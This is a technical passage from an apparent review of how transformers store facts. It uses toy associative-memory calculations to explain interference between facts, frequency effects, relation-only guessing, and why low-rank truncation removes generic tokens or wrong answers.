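Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues explains why a feed-forward layer learns the generic token before attention does, but it covers only a one-layer model and so doesn't address depth. Evidence about depth comes from their experiments with a two-layer transformer, in which they varied the type of each feed-forward layer, trained the model on the noisy recall task, and then removed one of the layers.

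| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Result of removing the first | Result of removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Generic token gets a high probability | Right answer gets a probability near 1 |
| Nonlinear | Linear | Right answer improves most | Right answer improves |
| Linear | Nonlinear | Generic token gets more probable | Right answer improves |

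When both layers are nonlinear, removing the second helps more, as in LASER, but when only the first is nonlinear, removing the first helps more. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine which layer stores the generic token. In all three models, the most useful layer to remove is nonlinear, and depth seems to matter only when both layers are nonlinear.

When Chen and colleagues trained a version of the model without feed-forward layers, the rank reduction that helped was in an attention matrix of the *first* layer. Keeping 5% of that matrix's rank slightly raised the probability of the right answer, while keeping 1% ruined the model.

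They don't explain why the effect is stronger in the nonlinear layer. That layer may have more capacity to learn, since with the usual fourfold widening its two matrices contain eight times as many weights as a single linear map. The starting sizes of the weights could also matter, because they affect how much one training step changes the output.

Training may favor the second of two nonlinear layers because its input is usually longer. That input is a sum of more vectors than the first layer's input, and the toy model's equations contain no normalization to rescale it. For a linear map, the change in a logit after one gradient step is proportional to the squared length of the input, so an input 1.5 times as long would make learning 2.25 times as fast.

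Most large language models rescale the stream before each feed-forward layer, which removes this advantage. Training the toy model with normalization and measuring how much each layer raises the generic token at every training step would show whether the second layer still learns to raise it first.

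## How wrong answers of the right kind get into the weights

GPT-J's small singular components produced both common words and wrong answers of the right kind. The frequency of "the" doesn't explain the wrong answers. Several accounts of training predict such mistakes, but in most of them the wrong answer ends up in the large components, which LASER keeps.

### What counts as an error

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) represents a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an answer a*(s, r). For Danielle Darrieux and "mother tongue", the answer is French. The set A_r contains every answer that r has for any subject, so here it is a set of languages. The model makes an error of the right kind if it ranks a wrong answer from A_r first. A generic token such as "the" lies outside A_r.

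This definition assumes that every question has exactly one right answer. Nichani and colleagues study only relations that meet this condition, which excludes cases like "a city in France". CounterFact also has only one accepted answer per question, so a true answer about someone who grew up with two languages may count as an error.

Errors of this kind can have different origins:

| Origin | Example | Wrong answer to expect |
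|---|---|---|
| False statement in the training text | A web page calls Darrieux a native speaker of Italian | Italian, for Darrieux only |
| Guess from the relation | Most people in the text are native speakers of English | English, for many people |
| Interference between stored facts | The model represents Darrieux much like an Italian actress | Italian, because it is true of the other actress |

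Only the false statement requires a mistake in the training data. A model can guess from the relation or mix up two similar subjects even if every sentence it learned from is true.

### Interference between two facts

In a linear associative memory, each stored fact contributes to the answer in proportion to how much its input vector overlaps with the question's. Retrieving one fact therefore also retrieves part of every other fact whose input vector overlaps with the question's.

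Suppose a memory holds the native languages of Danielle Darrieux (French) and Paul Citroen (Dutch). Their input vectors e₁ and e₂ have length one and an inner product of 0.6, and the training text states her language ten times as often as his. If the strength of each fact equals its number of mentions, with one mention for Citroen, the matrix is

W = 10 w_French e₁ᵀ + w_Dutch e₂ᵀ

and the scores are

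```
              French             Dutch
Darrieux        10           0.6 x 1 = 0.6
Citroen    0.6 x 10 = 6            1
```

The memory outputs "French" for Citroen, although no text contains this answer. This happens whenever the other fact is more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as frequent.

The matrix has singular values of about 10.0 and 0.8. For Citroen, its two components contribute

```
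                    French    Dutch
large component      6.04      0.36
small component     -0.04      0.64
```

Only the matrix's small component favours Dutch, the right answer, so truncation would delete it and leave the large component, which favours the wrong answer. In GPT-J, by contrast, the small components gave wrong answers.

Gradient descent does more than count mentions, because it corrects mistakes. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, derive how two overlapping facts develop under the cross-entropy loss. Let m₁ and m₂ be the leads in logits of the two right answers over the wrong ones, p₁ and p₂ the frequencies of the facts, and κ the inner product of their inputs. If the answer vectors are orthogonal and have length one, a step with learning rate η changes the first lead by

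Δm₁ = 2η [ p₁ / (1 + exp(m₁)) − κ p₂ / (1 + exp(m₂)) ]

The second lead changes in the same way, with the indices swapped. Each fraction is a fact's frequency times the probability the model still gives its wrong answer. The error on each fact therefore raises that fact's lead and lowers the other fact's lead by κ times as much.

With the numbers above and η = 1, a memory that starts from zero and has only these two answers to choose from develops as follows:

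| Step | P(French) for Darrieux | P(Dutch) for Citroen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 26 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

At first, learning about Darrieux makes the memory worse on Citroen. By step 5, the remaining error on Darrieux is too small to make Citroen any worse, and at step 26 Dutch overtakes French as the answer for Citroen. Cabannes and colleagues prove that both answers eventually become correct in this setting, however unequal the frequencies are. The more frequent fact keeps an advantage of about ln(p₁/p₂), which is 2.3 logits here.

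Large learning rates speed up learning in the long run but make the early damage worse. At η = 20, the first step would put Dutch 9.1 logits behind French and raise the average loss above its starting value, even though the memory would already store the frequent fact. Cabannes and colleagues saw similar spikes and oscillations in a simplified two-layer transformer that learned to copy word pairs from 16,384 sequences. A wider model learned faster, which they attribute to its more nearly orthogonal embeddings.

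If GPT-J's training ended while some rare facts were still at the stage of step 5 or 10, the model would give wrong answers of the right kind for them. But truncation couldn't repair the two-person memory at that stage, because with only two answers, every training step changes the output along w_French − w_Dutch. The matrix therefore has a single singular component, which gives the right answer for Darrieux and the wrong one for Citroen.

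### Many small overlaps

An inner product of 0.6 means an angle of 53 degrees, but Wang and colleagues measured average angles close to 90 degrees between CounterFact facts in Llama-3. Strong interference between any two facts is therefore probably uncommon, but many weak overlaps can add up if the facts share an answer.

Nichani and colleagues prove that a d × d matrix with random input and output vectors can store on the order of d² facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, if each fact has its own answer. If many facts share an answer, the capacity may be as low as d, because small overlaps between the input vectors add up in the shared answer's score. For example, if a memory of GPT-J's width, d = 4,096, stores 10,000 French speakers with strength 1, a Dutch speaker's score for French is the sum of 10,000 overlaps. Each overlap is typically about 1/64 in size and equally likely to be positive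 or negative, so the sum is typically about √(10,000/4,096), or 1.6, in size. The right answer scores only about 1, so French would score higher than Dutch for roughly a quarter of Dutch speakers. If all 10,000 people had different answers, each wrong answer would typically score only about 0.016.

Many CounterFact questions have the same answer, because thousands of people share a language, a sport or a city. The most common answers would be the most frequent errors. But an answer shared by so many inputs also has a large singular component, so truncation would tend to keep it.

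Training can reduce this interference as long as the matrix has room for all the facts. When it doesn't, minimizing the cross-entropy loss may not minimize the error rate. Cabannes and colleagues give an example with three facts in two dimensions where the matrix with the lowest loss has an error rate 27 percentage points above the lowest possible. In an example with 30 facts, the difference is 22 points. The loss penalizes confident mistakes on rare facts so heavily that avoiding them can make the matrix get the most frequent fact wrong. In a simulation with five facts in three dimensions, however, the matrix kept the frequent facts.

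### Answering from the relation alone

A model can also give wrong answers of the right kind because it hasn't yet learned to use the subject. Nichani and colleagues study this with short artificial sequences that contain a subject and a relation among noise tokens. The model must predict the answer. To keep the mathematics tractable, they use one attention layer without softmax and give all tokens orthogonal vectors.

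Nichani and colleagues prove that when subjects greatly outnumber relations, training passes through a "hallucination stage" in which the model's prediction depends almost entirely on the relation. Asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage would name a random capital. The likely cause is again frequency. With 1,000 subjects and four relations, each relation occurs in a quarter of the sequences but each subject in only one in 1,000, so the weights for relations grow first.

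The experiment used 16 subjects and four relations, each with eight possible answers. The loss started at ln 32 ≈ 3.47, the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It then levelled off at ln 8 ≈ 2.08, the value for guessing among the eight that fit the relation, before falling to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this setup, so this plateau also occurs outside the conditions of the proof. It appeared again in a model with softmax and random vectors.

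These errors don't require the subjects to resemble each other, since the vectors in the theorem are all orthogonal. The questions share a relation. Suppose a feed-forward layer receives the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, as in one of the constructions by Nichani and colleagues. If all the subject and relation vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, the inputs for any two people's mother tongues have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

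Another of their constructions stores all the facts in attention and permanently keeps wrong answers of the right kind. The relation "mother tongue" adds 1 to the score of every language, and the subject "Darrieux" adds 1 to the score of every attribute stored for her, including French. French therefore scores 2, and every other language scores 1. The model always answers correctly, but if something weakens the subject's contribution, French loses its lead. The construction proves that a transformer can store facts this way, but it doesn't show that training produces such a transformer.

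By the theorem, the weights for subjects and noise tokens stay close to zero during the hallucination stage, so the large singular components, which hold the early guesses, must come from the relations. Truncating the matrix to those components at that point would keep the guesses and remove the first traces of the right answer.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar plateau in language models trained on synthetic biographies. The models first learned which values an attribute such as a birthplace tends to have. Their performance then stayed level before they learned facts about individual people. The attention circuits that recall depends on formed during this plateau. The plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn and was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

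However, the relation-only stage explains uncertain guesses better than confident errors. If eight answers are equally common, a model that has learned only the relation gives each a probability of 12.5%, less than it gives to "the". Zucchet and colleagues report that hallucinations appeared together with knowledge of individuals, after the plateau. Interference could explain this timing. Once the weights contain facts about particular people, a name that was not in the training data can overlap with some of them and retrieve a specific but wrong answer.

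Their fine-tuning experiments offer more direct evidence of interference. Teaching a trained model about new people quickly corrupted its existing memories in the feed-forward layers. The old facts were still true, so learning the new ones must have changed weights that also stored the old ones.

### Frequent facts that hide rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, propose a related effect in the output of language models. Dominant knowledge can obscure less prominent knowledge while a model generates text, so the model makes up details even if its training data are of high quality. According to their law, the rate of such errors rises linearly with the logarithm of three quantities: the relative popularity of the dominant knowledge, its relative length and the size of the model.

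In the two-person memory, the logit gap between the two facts also depends on the logarithm of their frequency ratio. When one fact is ten times as frequent as the other, the rarer one eventually trails by 2.3 logits, and at 100 times, by 4.6. But the law describes error rates rather than logits, so the similarity is only suggestive.

The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with this kind of interference. Larger models are usually wider, which should give them more room to keep facts apart. If they nevertheless make more of these errors, something other than crowded vectors must contribute. For example, larger models may generalize more readily from the dominant fact to similar cases. It is unclear from either explanation which singular components the dominant fact occupies.

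### Whether conflicting answers add up to "the"

Sharma and colleagues link the wrong answers to the common words by suggesting that conflicting answers in one matrix clash and produce a generic token. In the earlier arithmetic example of such a clash, "the" had two thirds of the logit of each part's preferred answer. It needs much less support if each part also lowers the other's answer, as with these contributions to the logits:

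```
                    right answer   wrong entity   "the"
large components         5             -4           1
small components        -4              5           1
all components           1              1           2
```

Each part alone gives its top answer a probability of 98%. Together they give "the" 58% and each of the two entities 21%. Neither part alone gives "the" a high probability. It ranks first only because the parts push toward different entities and those effects cancel out.

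More generally, let each part contribute a to the logit of its preferred answer, −b to the other answer and c to "the". Each part alone names an entity if a > c, and the two together produce "the" if a < 2c + b. Without mutual suppression (b = 0), each part must give "the" more than half the logit it gives its preferred answer. With strong suppression, a small contribution to "the" is enough.

Training makes some suppression likely, because each step lowers the logits of wrong tokens to which the model gave high probability. In the two-person memory, every step that raises one language's logit lowers the other's by the same amount. If the small components raised one language's logit and the large components raised the other's, their contributions could cancel completely.

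There is little evidence that this happens in GPT-J. Apart from a few examples, the only evidence is that the model's answers became less similar in meaning to the true ones as Sharma and colleagues added the larger components back. A clash would produce this result, but so would components that simply favour "the".

These explanations predict different changes in the logits. In the example above, removing the small components raises the logit of the right answer by 4 and lowers the logit of "the" by 1. If those components only favoured "the", removing them would lower its logit and leave the right answer's nearly unchanged. Chen and colleagues' result on the Madrid prompt fits the second prediction much better, because truncation lowered the logit of "the" far more than it raised the logit of "Spain".

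That is one prompt in Pythia-1B, and there is no sign that another country was competing with Spain. A fairer test would use the CounterFact questions for which GPT-J's small components alone produce a wrong entity. If a clash between the two entities is responsible, each entity's logit, relative to those of unrelated words, should be lower in the intact model than in the part that favours that entity.

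### From wrong answers to small components

None of these accounts alone proves that wrong answers go to small singular components. The wrong answer tends to be in a large component when one overlapping fact dominates another, when many people share an answer, or when a model has learned only the relation.

The earlier results on "the" imply one way a wrong entity can end up in a small component, because the calculation for inputs with a common part doesn't depend on what the generic token means. Suppose texts about many people sometimes continue "is a native speaker of" with the right language and sometimes, wrongly, with "English". "English" then plays the same role as "the" in the ten-city example. Its component starts large but can become the smallest once the components that distinguish the people have grown.

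However, this explanation would require the same false answer for many subjects. It could explain a tendency to answer "English" for everyone, but not an unusual answer to one question, such as "Portuguese" for the original language of the Russian film *Hussar Ballad*. A false statement about a single subject is a separate association that doesn't share this direction. If it is rare, it may have a small component of its own, but it is unclear why that component would outweigh the right answer.

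A direct test would have to follow these errors through training, and none of these studies reports one. Cabannes and colleagues track how far right answers lead, and Nichani and colleagues track the loss. Sharma and colleagues decompose the weights only of finished models.

Pythia's public checkpoints would suit such a test. One could select questions that the final model answers with a wrong entity, decompose U_out at each checkpoint, and measure how much each component adds to the wrong answer's lead over the right one. If these errors begin as guesses from the relation, large components should contribute most to that lead at first. Smaller ones would have to contribute most later in training to match what Sharma and colleagues found in GPT-J.
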